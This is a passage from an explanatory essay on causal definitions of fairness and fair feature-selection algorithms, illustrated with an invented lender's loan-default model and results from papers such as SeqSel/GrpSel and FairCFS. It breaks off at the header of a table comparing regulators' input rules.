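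A lender can also apply the idea to its records instead of its model. Salimi and colleagues add and delete training records until the outcome is unrelated to the inadmissible variables once the admissible ones are known. Their methods scale poorly to large tables. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) instead estimates how the inputs occur together and how the outcome depends on the admissible inputs alone, then generates new records from those estimates. In the lender's repaired records, group B would still live mostly by the river, but borrowers with the same loan length would default equally often wherever they lived.

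On a census dataset with about 196,000 records and 28 columns, the repair took less than two minutes. It reduced discrimination by 59% to 77%, depending on the kind of model trained on the repaired data, and lowered predictive performance by less than 0.7%. Zheng and colleagues also ran it on 60 million artificial records with up to 70 columns. The only earlier method that could handle any of those tables ran out of memory at 20 columns.

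CausalPre needs no causal graph, but the user must still list which columns are admissible and which are inadmissible. Salimi and colleagues treat a column on neither list as inadmissible, whereas CausalPre lets it influence the outcome. If a lender forgot to list surname initials, Salimi and colleagues' method would exclude them and CausalPre would keep them.

### Forbidding routes through chosen proxies

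Kilbertus and colleagues have names for these two attitudes. On the "skeptic viewpoint", every route from race is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. On the "benevolent viewpoint", every route is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that the user has labelled as a proxy. If postcode is the proxy, the benevolent requirement is

P(Ŷ | do(postcode = riverside)) = P(Ŷ | do(postcode = hillside)).

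The lender can meet this requirement by dropping postcode, because postcode affects no other input in its graph. Suppose the lender also recorded each applicant's repair bills, and living by the river added $200 a year to them. Dropping postcode would no longer be enough, because the bills would carry its influence into the model. To remove that influence, the lender would have to subtract $200 from the bills of riverside applicants, and it would have to use postcode, the forbidden input, to identify them.

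Surname initial meets the benevolent requirement because nobody labelled it as a proxy and moving someone to the riverside would not change their surname. But once postcode is removed, the model would start to rely on surname initial.

### Measuring the effect along one path

Labeling variables is not enough when a variable lies on both an allowed path and a forbidden one. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, therefore label whole paths. They define discrimination as a path-specific effect, the part of the effect of race that travels along the forbidden paths. Calculating it involves setting race to B along those paths and to A along all the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a procedure that works in any graph. It calculates every variable with race set to A, then recalculates them all with race set to B, passing on the new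 values only along the chosen paths.

In the invented town, the forbidden path is race → postcode → default, and the lender permits everything that runs through duration. Let R be 0 for group A and 1 for group B, D be 1 for a long loan, and P be 1 for a riverside postcode. The figures from the town give a linear model:

average D = 0.25 + 0.5R

average P = 0.25 + 0.5R

default risk in % = 5 + 15D + 5P

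(The risk is an average over browser types, and the effect of duration includes the part that runs through the instalment.) The calculation compares two averages:

1. With race set to A on both routes, the risk is 5 + 15 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 10%.
2. With race set to B on the postcode route only, the risk is 5 + 15 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.75 = 12.5%.

The effect along the forbidden path is the difference, 2.5 percentage points. In a linear model, a quicker way to calculate it is to multiply the numbers on the arrows. The postcode route gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points and the duration route gives 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. These add up to the whole 10-point gap between the groups, so a quarter of the gap comes through the postcode route, which the lender forbids.

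To address those 2.5 points, Nabi and Shpitser would have the lender fit a model that stays as close as possible to the data while keeping the forbidden effect within chosen limits. The finished model averages over the variables on the forbidden path, so two applicants with the same loan length and race would get the same prediction wherever they lived.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this discards fair information about the individual along with the unfair information. In the linear case, they would keep the postcode and subtract the path-specific effect from the prediction for each member of group B.

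| Applicant with a short loan | Risk before correction | Risk after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, hillside | 5% | 5% |
| Group A, riverside | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, hillside | 5% | 2.5% |
| Group B, riverside | 10% | 7.5% |

This correction removes group B's average disadvantage from living near the river more often. But two applicants with the same loan and postcode now get different predictions because of their race, which an American court might well treat as disparate treatment. A riverside applicant from group B also still has a predicted risk 5 points higher than a hillside applicant from the same group, so the correction doesn't address the objection that lenders shouldn't judge her by her postcode.

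Both approaches need strong assumptions about unrecorded causes. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) shows, from how the data were selected, that the conditions that guarantee a correct estimate do not hold in the census experiments used to demonstrate these methods.

### Exempting what a critical input explains

An employer may want to keep inputs it would not defend as essential. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, imagine a company that hires programmers for safety-critical work. It has to give a coding test a lot of weight, even if one group does worse on it. But 60% of applicants pass and the company can interview only 10%, so it would also like to use reference letters. Dutta and colleagues call the test a critical feature and split the total disparity in two:

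total disparity = exempt disparity + non-exempt disparity.

The exempt part of the disparity is the part that the critical features account for. The company may use the letters as long as they add no disparity beyond that. The lender's critical feature is duration, so postcode can stay in the model only to the extent that it adds no disparity beyond what duration accounts for.

Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have. For example, it should be zero if race has no causal influence on the prediction, and it should never rise when the user declares another feature critical. They construct a measure with all six, but calculating it requires the true causal model. They also prove that no measure calculated from the records alone can have all six. One of the substitutes they examine is

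Uni(race : Ŷ | duration),

the "unique" information about race that the prediction provides and duration does not.

Such a substitute can fail in the town example. A model that uses duration and postcode together carries unique information about race, but one that uses only postcode does not, because duration is an equally good clue to race. A lender could therefore ignore the approved input, rely entirely on the forbidden one, and still score zero. Another substitute, the mutual information between race and the prediction once duration is known, would detect this lender's use of postcode. However, Dutta and colleagues show that it can also flag models on which race has no causal influence.

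### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim sort every link between race and an outcome into three kinds. A direct effect runs along the arrow from race to the outcome, an indirect effect runs through mediators, and a spurious effect comes from whatever race and the outcome share without one causing the other. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built software that calculates all three. Write Y(B, W(A)) for the outcome with race set to B and the mediators W left as they would be for group A. Then

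direct effect = P(Y(B, W(A)) = y) − P(Y(A, W(A)) = y)

indirect effect = P(Y(A, W(B)) = y) − P(Y(A, W(A)) = y)

spurious effect = observed gap between the groups − total effect of race.

The user then names a "business necessity set", the kinds of link that may remain. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) tried four versions of this set on the same data. With an empty set, predictions came closest to statistical parity, where each group gets favourable predictions at the same rate. Permitting everything except the direct effect should bring predictions close to predictive parity, where a given prediction means the same thing for members of either group. On this account, supporters of these two standards, which people usually present as rival definitions of fairness, disagree about which kinds of link may remain.

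The three-way split does not help the invented lender much. In the lender's graph, race has no direct arrow to default and shares no causes with it, so the whole 10-point gap is indirect. A rule that permits indirect effects would allow postcode, while one that forbids them would also exclude duration. *Causal Fairness Analysis* acknowledges the same difficulty with two common causes, only one of which counts as discriminatory to use, and proposes measuring each variable's contribution separately. For the lender, this again gives the 2.5 and 7.5 points.

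The user also has to decide which variables are mediators and which are confounders (variables behind the spurious effect), and the calculation is reliable only if that decision is right. Berarducci and colleagues measured how sex was related to low income in American census data. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, being female had a direct effect of about 16 percentage points. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the direct effect was −0.5 points, and nearly all of the gap was attributed to the spurious effect. They concluded that there was no substantial discrimination. But the relationship column contains entries such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex and can hardly come before it.

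### When permitted and forbidden inputs interact

Dropping a disallowed input can distort the effect a model assigns to an allowed one. If the lender drops postcode, the model attributes some of the flood risk to loan duration, because people with long loans more often live by the river. A model with duration alone gives long loans 16.3 points of extra risk, although the loan length itself causes only 15. The other 1.3 points come from flood risk, and the model adds them to every long loan, including the many held by borrowers who don't live by the river.

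In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) therefore require that the forbidden input have no influence on a fair predictor's output, and that the permitted input have exactly the influence it has in reality. The lender can meet both requirements by fitting a model with duration and postcode, then giving every applicant the average postcode value of 0.5. The predicted risk is then 7.5%, plus 15 percentage points for a long loan.

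This works because the two risks simply add up. Suppose instead that a long loan adds 15 points on the hillside but 25 by the river, since it leaves more months in which a flood could strike. A model that ignores postcode has to give a long loan the same extra risk everywhere, and no single figure is right for both places. Edström and colleagues prove that, for a permitted input w and a forbidden input x with direct effects on the outcome, a predictor that meets both demands exists if and only if

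∂²E[Y | inputs] / ∂w∂x = 0.

In words, the effect of the permitted input must not depend on the value of the forbidden one. The theorem concerns inputs on a continuous scale, but the same reasoning applies to the lender's two-valued inputs. They call this a strong assumption in practice. In their simulations, when the inputs' effects added up, stronger penalties brought the predictor closer to both goals. When the effects multiplied each other, stronger penalties weakened the forbidden influence but did not make the permitted influence more accurate. In that case, a lender has to decide which goal matters more, and the causal graph provides no basis for choosing.

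Interaction also makes the size of a path's effect unclear, because it depends on which path changes first. With the 25-point figure, moving from group A's postcodes to group B's adds 3.75 points to the average risk if loan lengths stay as they are in group A, but 6.25 points if they have already changed to those of group B. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference in a linear model whose mediators are unrelated once race and the confounders are known, but few real lenders can count on those conditions.

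### Was department choice a fair route at Berkeley?

The standard test case for these definitions is Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973, when women applied more often than men to the most selective departments. The causal graph has an arrow from sex to department, one from department to admission, and possibly one directly from sex to admission. The process fails counterfactual fairness because sex affects admission through department choice. If department is a resolving or admissible variable, only the direct arrow matters. Women did slightly better than men once analysts adjusted for department.

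Most of the technical papers take the permissive view. Kilbertus and colleagues use department choice as their example of a resolving variable, Salimi and colleagues expect users to label it admissible, and Chiappa and Gillam write that its effect "is not unfair". None of them argues for the label at length. Peter Bickel and his co-authors, who published the original analysis in 1975, were less comfortable. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Loftus and colleagues, that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" into crowded and poorly funded fields.

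Both views are consistent with the same admission figures and the same arrows in the graph. Part of the disagreement is about whom to hold responsible. The English department's admissions committee cannot change how its applicants grew up, so it seems reasonable to judge the committee only by how it treats the people who apply. The university decides how many places each department offers, so it bears more responsibility if the fields that women choose have too few places. One could therefore consistently label department choice as permitted when judging the committee and forbidden when judging the university.

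Comparing men and women within each department is not a perfect test of the committees either. Salimi and colleagues describe a hypothetical college where both departments admit purely on qualifications, yet one admits all of its male applicants and only 80% of its female applicants, because qualifications affected where people applied. Department is then a collider, and looking at one department at a time makes sex and qualifications appear related. Equal rates within departments could hide a direct effect in the same way.

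### Where could the list of permitted routes come from?

Each of these definitions requires someone to list variables before the calculation starts. The definitions also differ in how they treat a variable that race affects but nobody thought to list, such as surname initial.

| Definition | What the user supplies | An unlisted variable that race affects |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Protected attributes | Forbidden, unless the influence of race cancels out |
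| No unresolved discrimination | Resolving variables | Forbidden, unless race reaches it only through a listed one |
| Justifiable fairness | Admissible variables | Forbidden, unless race reaches it only through a listed one |
| No non-exempt disparity | Critical features | Usable if it adds no disparity |
| Path-specific fairness | Forbidden paths | Permitted |
| No proxy discrimination | Proxies | Permitted, unless a listed proxy affects it |
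| Business necessity set | Permitted kinds of link | Treated like the rest of its kind |

Even counterfactual fairness depends on which attributes the user lists as protected. Kusner and colleagues note that it would let a model use the race of an applicant's mother, because the mother's race is a cause of the applicant's race rather than an effect. They answer that the user should have listed the mother's race as protected too.

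The researchers acknowledge that people have to classify the variables. Salimi and colleagues write that "only users can identify this classification", and Dutta and colleagues assume that the critical features are known. In his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Niki Kilbertus describes labelling variables as "making deliberate judgment calls". Leaving this judgment to users is reasonable, but a lender still needs grounds for making it.

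The most common ground for allowing an input is its relevance to the job. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants, although the path from sex to test result to hiring decision looks the same in both graphs. Dutta and colleagues give the similar example of firefighters, who must carry people out of burning buildings. Relevance works well when a job has a definite task that people can describe separately from the prediction. But a lender's task is to get its money back, so relevance would rule out surname initial and permit everything that affects default. That includes duration, postcode and even browser type, because one browser garbles the payment page and makes borrowers miss payments.

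The law can also supply a list. The US Equal Pay Act explicitly exempts pay differences between men and women that merit or seniority explains. Case law is less definite. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 federal appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the ...". They read this as a question about the direct effect alone, which would allow every mediated route. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also links disparate treatment to direct effects, but adds that disparate impact law may cover indirect and spurious effects unless business necessity excuses them. A lender that relies on the law therefore has to know which doctrine applies to it, and that can change even when the causal graph does not. When the CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rules in 2026, the route through postcode became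 legally safer for many American lenders to use.

Some legal limits have no causal counterpart. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, though it presumably still affects the borrower's finances after that. Mitchell and colleagues describe such time limits as normative decisions about how to evaluate a person.

The lender permitted duration on the grounds that applicants choose it. Loftus and colleagues connect this idea to luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that people should not be worse off because of things outside their control. They also cite experiments in which most participants wanted to even out unequal rewards, to a degree that depended on how much control people had over those rewards. Choice separates duration from surname initial, but it separates duration less clearly from postcode, because people also choose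 where to live, within what they can afford. A rule based on choice would also permit browser type, which applicants choose freely but which has no bearing on whether they can afford a loan.

The lender could investigate how freely borrowers chose their loan length. It could check whether its staff offered both lengths to everyone, and how many of group B's long-loan borrowers could have afforded the larger instalments of a short loan. If most could not, the lender would lose its reason for allowing the route.

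## Can an algorithm choose fair inputs without being given the causal graph?

Suppose a lender has checked that borrowers choose their own loan length, and so declares duration admissible. A real credit file has hundreds of other columns, and nobody can reliably draw the causal arrows between all of them. Galhotra and colleagues wrote two algorithms, SeqSel and GrpSel, for a user in this position. They had in mind an engineer who joins new tables to an existing dataset and wants to know which new columns are safe to add.

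The user supplies a list of admissible variables and a set of records that include the protected attribute. The algorithms look for the largest set of other inputs that a model can use alongside the admissible ones and still be causally fair. Their definition of causal fairness is looser than Salimi and colleagues' justifiable fairness. Changing the protected attribute must make no difference when someone sets only the admissible variables from outside, but it may make a difference when other variables are set too. The hypothetical college where one department admits only men and the other only women would pass if nobody had declared department admissible.

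Without a graph, the algorithms have to infer from the data which variables are connected. If browser type is independent of race in the lender's records, they infer that no open path connects the two. This inference requires the faithfulness assumption, that variables are independent in the data only where the graph separates them. Galhotra and colleagues also assume that the lender will train an optimal model, one that predicts default as well as the chosen inputs allow.

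### SeqSel and the lender

SeqSel checks each candidate input in up to two phases:

1. Keep the input if it is independent of race once some of the admissible variables, or none, are held fixed.
2. Otherwise, keep it if it is independent of default once all the admissible variables and everything kept in phase one are held fixed.

With duration as the only admissible variable, and enough records for the tests to be right, the lender gets these results.

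| Input | Independent of race? | Independent of default? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment | Yes, once duration is fixed | Not tested | Keep |
| Browser type | Yes, with nothing fixed | Not tested | Keep |
| Postcode | No | No | Reject |
| Surname initial | No | No | Reject |

SeqSel is right to reject the surname initial in phase two, even though the initial has no effect on anything. When the model doesn't have the postcode, the initial helps it predict default. Among borrowers with short loans, those with initials from N to Z default at a rate of 7.7%, compared with 6.4% for the rest, and an optimal model would use that difference.

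Now suppose the lender declares postcode admissible too. The initial is still related to race, so it still fails phase one. But phase two now holds postcode fixed, and the initial then adds no information about default, so SeqSel keeps it. The records are the same in both runs, and the result changed because the lender's list of admissible variables changed. If the lender had declared nothing admissible, SeqSel would have kept only browser type.

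### Testing inputs in groups

SeqSel needs at least one test for every input. GrpSel saves tests by pooling inputs, much as laboratories pool blood samples. It first tests whether all the candidate inputs together are independent of race. If they are, it keeps them all. If not, it splits them at random into two halves and tests each half, continuing down to single inputs where necessary. It then tests the remaining inputs against default in the same way.

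When only one of 1,024 candidate inputs is biased and there is one fixed set of admissible variables, checking the candidates against race takes 21 group tests instead of 1,024 individual ones. The saving disappears when many inputs are biased. The invented lender, with two biased inputs out of four, would need more tests with GrpSel than with SeqSel.

### Safe inputs that the tests miss

Some inputs are safe by this definition even though they fail both phases. Suppose the lender also records whether borrowers pay automatically, which prevents missed payments. People with long loans and cautious people are both more likely to set up automatic payments. Cautious people also prefer long loans because the instalments are smaller, and caution is unrelated to race.

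Automatic payment is related to race among all borrowers, because race affects loan duration and duration affects automatic payment. Comparing only borrowers with the same loan duration doesn't remove the relationship, because duration is a collider between race and caution. Few members of group A take long loans, so those who do are more likely to be cautious. If someone assigned loan durations from outside, the relationship would disappear, because race would have no way to affect automatic payment.

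Galhotra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every safe input that passes neither phase is of this kind. Their algorithms missed one such input in a simulated dataset with 1,000 variables. They leave open whether further independence tests could find these inputs.

But "safe" has a narrow meaning here. In the lender's actual records, group A's long-loan borrowers would pay automatically more often than group B's. A model that used this input would, on average, rate them as less risky than group B borrowers with the same loan. The definition permits this because the difference would disappear if someone assigned loan lengths from outside, even though nobody will actually do so.

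### Results on real and simulated data

Galhotra and colleagues tested their algorithms in five settings, two of which use the same American survey of medical spending. They measured dependence on the protected attribute by conditional mutual information given the admissible variables.

| Data and protected attribute | Admissible variables | Tests: SeqSel | Tests: GrpSel | Dependence in the recorded outcome | Dependence in the predictions |
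|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, race | Arthritis | 343 | 247 | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| Medical survey, race | Arthritis, mental health | 420 | 390 | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| German credit, age | Account status | 525 | 81 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race | Prior convictions, age, severity of charge | 257 | 83 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Census income (Adult), gender | Hours, occupation, age, education | 125 | 23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

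Age is the protected attribute in the German data and an admissible variable in two of the other settings. The algorithms did not assign these roles, though the difference may be defensible because lending and bail are different decisions.

The last two columns compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes, not with the predictions of a model that had every input. Galhotra and colleagues made this comparison using the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. A model with every input was the most accurate and had the widest gaps. A model with only the admissible variables had small gaps but was much less accurate. The two selectors kept the gaps small without losing much accuracy. Selecting inputs took less than ten minutes on each real dataset. The researchers also tried learning the whole causal graph first with the PC algorithm, a standard method, but the resulting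 model was less accurate. The number of tests such methods need generally grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Another experiment changed how strongly the protected attribute affected the target through particular variables, as if flooding in the invented town had become worse after the lender trained its model. The selectors' error-rate gaps stayed at zero, while those of earlier methods that alter the training data rose by up to 15%. Leaving an input out helps here because a change in an input can't affect a model that doesn't use it. But the experiment changed only the strength of existing arrows. If the lender's staff started setting instalments by race, that would add an arrow from race to instalments, and the earlier classification of instalments would be wrong.

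Causal fairness also doesn't guarantee those zero gaps. Galhotra and colleagues write that causal fairness implies group fairness, and use that to justify measuring error-rate gaps. The invented lender is a counterexample. If it refuses every long loan and considers nothing else, it is causally fair because duration is admissible, but it still turns away far more of group B's good borrowers than group A's. The paper's COMPAS result also suggests that causal fairness doesn't ensure group fairness. The predictions showed no measurable dependence on race given the admissible variables, but the researchers observed that those variables were correlated with race and that this affected the model's fairness.

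### When too little data counts as fairness

A test of independence assumes that two variables are unrelated and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. SeqSel keeps an input when the test does not reject independence, so it is more likely to keep an input when there are few records.

Suppose 54% of group A and 46% of group B own a certain brand of phone. With 500 borrowers from each group and the 1% threshold that Galhotra and colleagues used by default, a standard test would miss this difference about half the time. One such input would hardly matter, but suppose a data broker sells the lender a hundred of them, all unrelated to one another within each group. About fifty would pass the test, and together they would predict a borrower's group correctly about 71% of the time. Postcode, which SeqSel rejected, predicts it correctly 75% of the time.

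A longer list of admissible variables makes phase one even easier to pass. Phase one keeps an input if it appears independent of race when at least one subset of the admissible variables is held fixed. The census data has four admissible variables, which form 16 subsets, so a biased input has up to 16 chances to pass.

The paper's main evidence for GrpSel is a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 inputs, in which SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 inputs that were independent of the protected attribute and GrpSel dropped fewer than 5. GrpSel runs fewer tests, which does reduce false alarms. But the count covers only fair inputs wrongly dropped, so a test that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score. A lender most needs to know how many biased inputs each algorithm wrongly kept. A joint test of hundreds of inputs on 1,000 records could easily miss one weak proxy among them, and GrpSel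 would then keep the whole group.

The 47 is also suspiciously high. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, we would expect at most about 10 wrongly dropped inputs out of 1,000, so the test may have been producing more false alarms than it should. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, studied kernel tests, the kind Galhotra and colleagues used. To check whether postcode and race are related once income is fixed, a kernel test estimates how each depends on income, then checks whether what is left over is related. Errors in those estimates can create a relationship that isn't there. He and colleagues also found that tuning a test to detect more real dependence tends to make its false alarms worse.

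The invented lender can solve all this by collecting more data. Duration takes only two values, so the lender can run an ordinary test among short loans and another among long ones. Income is harder, because almost no two borrowers have exactly the same income. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) showed that if a test must limit its false alarms for every continuous distribution at once, it can't detect any dependence more often than it raises false alarms. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) considered a weaker requirement, that for each distribution the false-alarm rate settle below the limit as records accumulate. Tests that meet this requirement can detect many kinds of dependence. But Sutherland proved that for every such test, there are dependent variables that it flags hardly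 more often than its permitted false-alarm rate, however many records it has.

The cases behind these proofs can be very contrived. He and colleagues describe one in which two variables are related only through the thirtieth decimal place of a third, and no lender records income that precisely. The shortage of records seems to me a bigger practical problem, though it can be partly remedied.

The lender can estimate how strongly an input is related to race, with a margin of error, and keep the input only if even the top of that range is below a limit that someone has to choose. Having fewer records would widen the range and make the input more likely to be dropped. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness (2025)* moves toward this approach by using an estimate of conditional mutual information to choose inputs, and warns that low rejection rates do not establish independence.

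### Two harmless inputs that reveal race together

Suppose each applicant's file contains the result of a fair coin toss, X1. It also contains X2, which is the same as X1 for members of racial group A and the opposite for members of racial group B. X2 is then the XOR, or "exclusive or", of X1 and race. In each group, half the applicants have heads for X1 and half have heads for X2, so each input alone is independent of race. Together they reveal race exactly, because they match for everyone in group A and differ for everyone in group B.

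SeqSel tests the inputs separately and keeps both. GrpSel's joint test can detect that the pair is related to race, but GrpSel then splits the pair and keeps both inputs because each passes the test on its own. An optimal model would combine them to infer race, and use race to help predict the missing postcode. In the invented town, its predicted risk for every group B borrower would be 2.5 percentage points higher than for a group A borrower with the same loan.

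The paper's proofs, including one that two sets of inputs that are fair separately are also fair together, don't cover this example because they assume faithfulness. Under faithfulness, a variable is never independent of another that it has an arrow to, but here race has an arrow to X2 and is independent of it.

There are less artificial ways to break the assumption. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, give the classic example of birth control pills, which can raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill and thrombosis would appear unrelated. Exact formulas can break faithfulness too, and the lender's graph contains one. All its loans are the same size, so duration determines the instalment. Once the instalment is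 fixed, duration tells the lender nothing more about default, despite the arrow between them. (This does no harm here, because the lender uses both.)

If you picked the probabilities in a graph at random, the chance of a perfect cancellation would be zero. This is the usual defence of faithfulness, but a lender with limited data also needs any dependence to be large enough to detect. Suppose the coin lands heads 52% of the time. X2 is then heads for 52% of group A and 48% of group B, so faithfulness holds and the proofs apply. With 500 borrowers from each group, a test at the 1% threshold would detect this difference only about one time in ten. The other nine times, SeqSel would probably keep a pair of inputs that identifies everyone's race.

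Researchers therefore also study "strong" faithfulness, which requires real dependences to be large enough to detect. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference (2012)* found that this requirement can be quite restrictive even with three variables.

One response is to test inputs jointly. Marx and colleagues showed how to find XOR relationships among three variables. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) extended the idea to larger groups in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*. In one of their simulations, a variable usually equalled 1 when exactly one of three others did. With 100 records, a standard method found 28% of the relevant variables, while theirs found all of them when it considered four variables at a time. With 1,000 records, the standard method also found them all.

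Joint testing, however, requires far more tests. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the tests would flag about 5,000 of them even if every pair were harmless. An XOR pair is unlikely to turn up in a credit file by accident, but a data broker who wanted to get race past SeqSel could build one, so the algorithm is a poor defence against a dishonest supplier.

### Inputs that a perfect model would ignore

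Phase two keeps inputs that carry information about race because an optimal model does not need them. It kept the surname initial for this reason when the lender declared postcode admissible. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for these inputs depends on the model being optimal, whereas inputs that pass phase one are safe in any model.

Real models are not optimal, and in the paper's experiments several of the inputs kept in phase two contributed to the predictions. The researchers mention this as a benefit, because these inputs can help an imperfect model predict better. But a model that puts any weight on the surname initial is using a clue to race.

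The choice of model may be partly responsible. Galhotra and colleagues used logistic regression with the default settings of a popular software library, which penalise large weights. This penalty tends to spread weight across related inputs, so the initial could receive a little of the weight that would otherwise go to postcode and duration. A cautious lender should skip phase two. In theory the lender loses nothing, since an optimal model would have ignored those inputs anyway.

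### Can the list of admissible variables go too?

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that there are no clear criteria for declaring a variable admissible, and that different lists lead to different verdicts on the same input. The surname initial example supports their objection. Their algorithm, FairCFS (Fair Causal Feature Selection), replaces the list of admissible variables with Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once you know the blanket, nothing else in the data helps you predict the variable.

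FairCFS finds the Markov blankets of the target and the protected attribute, then selects only from inputs in the target's blanket. It keeps an input outside the protected attribute's blanket if the input is independent of the protected attribute given that blanket. It keeps an input in both blankets only if the input is independent of the protected attribute given some other part of the protected attribute's blanket.

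In the lender's graph, the blanket of default contains duration, instalment, postcode and browser type. The blanket of race contains duration, postcode and surname initial. FairCFS rejects duration and postcode, because race affects both directly, and keeps instalment and browser type. But a small instalment means a long loan, so a lender that refused everyone with a small instalment would make the same decisions as one that refused every long loan.

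The mistake is in the check for inputs outside race's blanket, which all of them pass by the definition of a blanket. The instalment adds no information about race once the duration is known, but the model doesn't have the duration, because FairCFS has just removed it. The accompanying proof compares predictions only between people with the same values for everything in the blanket, here loan length, postcode and initial. So FairCFS does have a list of admissible variables, made up of whatever is in race's blanket, and nobody has considered whether those variables should be on it. The resulting model also fails interventional fairness, the standard that Ling and colleagues adopt, because changing race would change loan lengths and therefore instalments.

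Their experiments look better than this suggests. The table compares the two algorithms using logistic regression. The gap is the difference between groups' positive prediction rates, in percentage points.

| Data | Accuracy: SeqSel | Accuracy: FairCFS | Gap: SeqSel | Gap: FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 69.8% | 69.8% | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| COMPAS | 63.0% | 57.2% | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Credit card customers | 77.9% | 77.9% | 0 | 0 |
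| Law school | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Online courses | 68.1% | 68.0% | 0.9 | 0 |
| School mathematics | 82.1% | 91.9% | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| School Portuguese | 87.5% | 92.8% | 9.4 | 5.7 |

FairCFS has the smaller gap on five of the seven datasets and ties on one. About 77.9% of the credit card customers did not default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everybody would have exactly the accuracy in the table and a gap of zero. Both algorithms therefore seem to have left the model with too little information to tell customers apart. The zero gaps for law school and online courses probably have the same explanation. On COMPAS, FairCFS narrowed the gap, but its accuracy was much lower than the roughly 68% reached by selectors that ignored fairness. Ling and colleagues warn that their independence tests may be unreliable on small datasets, such as the two school ones, which have 395 and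 649 students.

Later work has mostly changed other parts of the problem. *Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) handles inputs that arrive one at a time, but applies the same blanket condition as FairCFS. In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025) search data on reoffending and liver transplants for signs that the protected attribute directly affects the outcome. Their method ran at least 46 times as fast as competing methods, but it doesn't choose inputs for a model. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, works from a rough graph of clusters of variables.

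Of the recent methods, CausalPre is the closest to SeqSel, but it rewrites the lender's records instead of dropping inputs. Zheng and colleagues designed it partly because forcing records to satisfy independence conditions can distort them. In their example of hiring for manual labour, such a repair could leave data in which every man is strong and every woman is weak. CausalPre avoids this by preserving the relationships among the inputs, but it still assumes faithfulness and depends on the user's lists.

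## Does leaving an input out keep its information out?

A lender that runs SeqSel or FairCFS gets a list of inputs to drop, and may then tell applicants that it doesn't use those facts about them. In 2019, after a man received an Apple Card credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's, Goldman Sachs similarly replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis argues that such a reply proves little, because the rest of a person's data can reveal the missing fact. She considers it a fallacy to keep judging lending models by their inputs when machine learning has made the inputs a poor guide to what a model does.

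### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis tested this argument on the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's records of mortgage applications from 1990. The records are unusually detailed, with more than 40 variables covering borrowers' finances, credit histories and neighbourhoods, as well as their race, sex, age and marital status. They do not show who later defaulted, so Gillis fitted a model of which applications lenders had approved, scaled it to match published default rates, and used it to simulate whether each borrower defaulted. She then trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and examined its predictions for another 2,000.

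Gillis used the other variables to predict two protected attributes, to find out how much they reveal. The AUC was 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status, where guessing would give 0.5. The dataset has only about 3,000 records, so two samples of 2,000 must share some people. If she used the same samples here, the overlap would inflate these figures. Most of the variables were traditional ones, and Gillis expects shopping or payment data to reveal even more.

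A model that could infer someone's age does not necessarily use it. If race predicts default only indirectly, in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, it adds less to the prediction once the lender records the factors it stood in for. Age may affect repayment directly, for example if an older borrower dies before paying off the loan. More data can then make age easier to infer without making it less useful for prediction. Gillis imagines a lender that excludes age but gives its algorithm each applicant's Amazon purchases, which could reveal it.

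In the invented town, loan duration, postcode and surname initial together identify a borrower's race correctly 86% of the time. Identifying race doesn't help a model with all three inputs predict default, because race adds no information about default once the model has duration and postcode. Gillis's simulation is similar, because race was not an input to the model that generated the defaults. The simulation can show that other inputs reveal protected attributes and produce different predictions for different groups, but it can't show that an algorithm would recover race because race itself mattered.

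### Three rules about inputs

Gillis considers three rules a regulator might impose: exclude the protected attribute, exclude its proxies too, or allow only inputs from an approved list. The table applies them to the invented lender, assuming the lender trains an optimal model under each rule. The table omits browser type and instalment, which add no information about race.

| Rule | Inputs left | How often they identify race correctly | Gap between the groups' average predicted risk |
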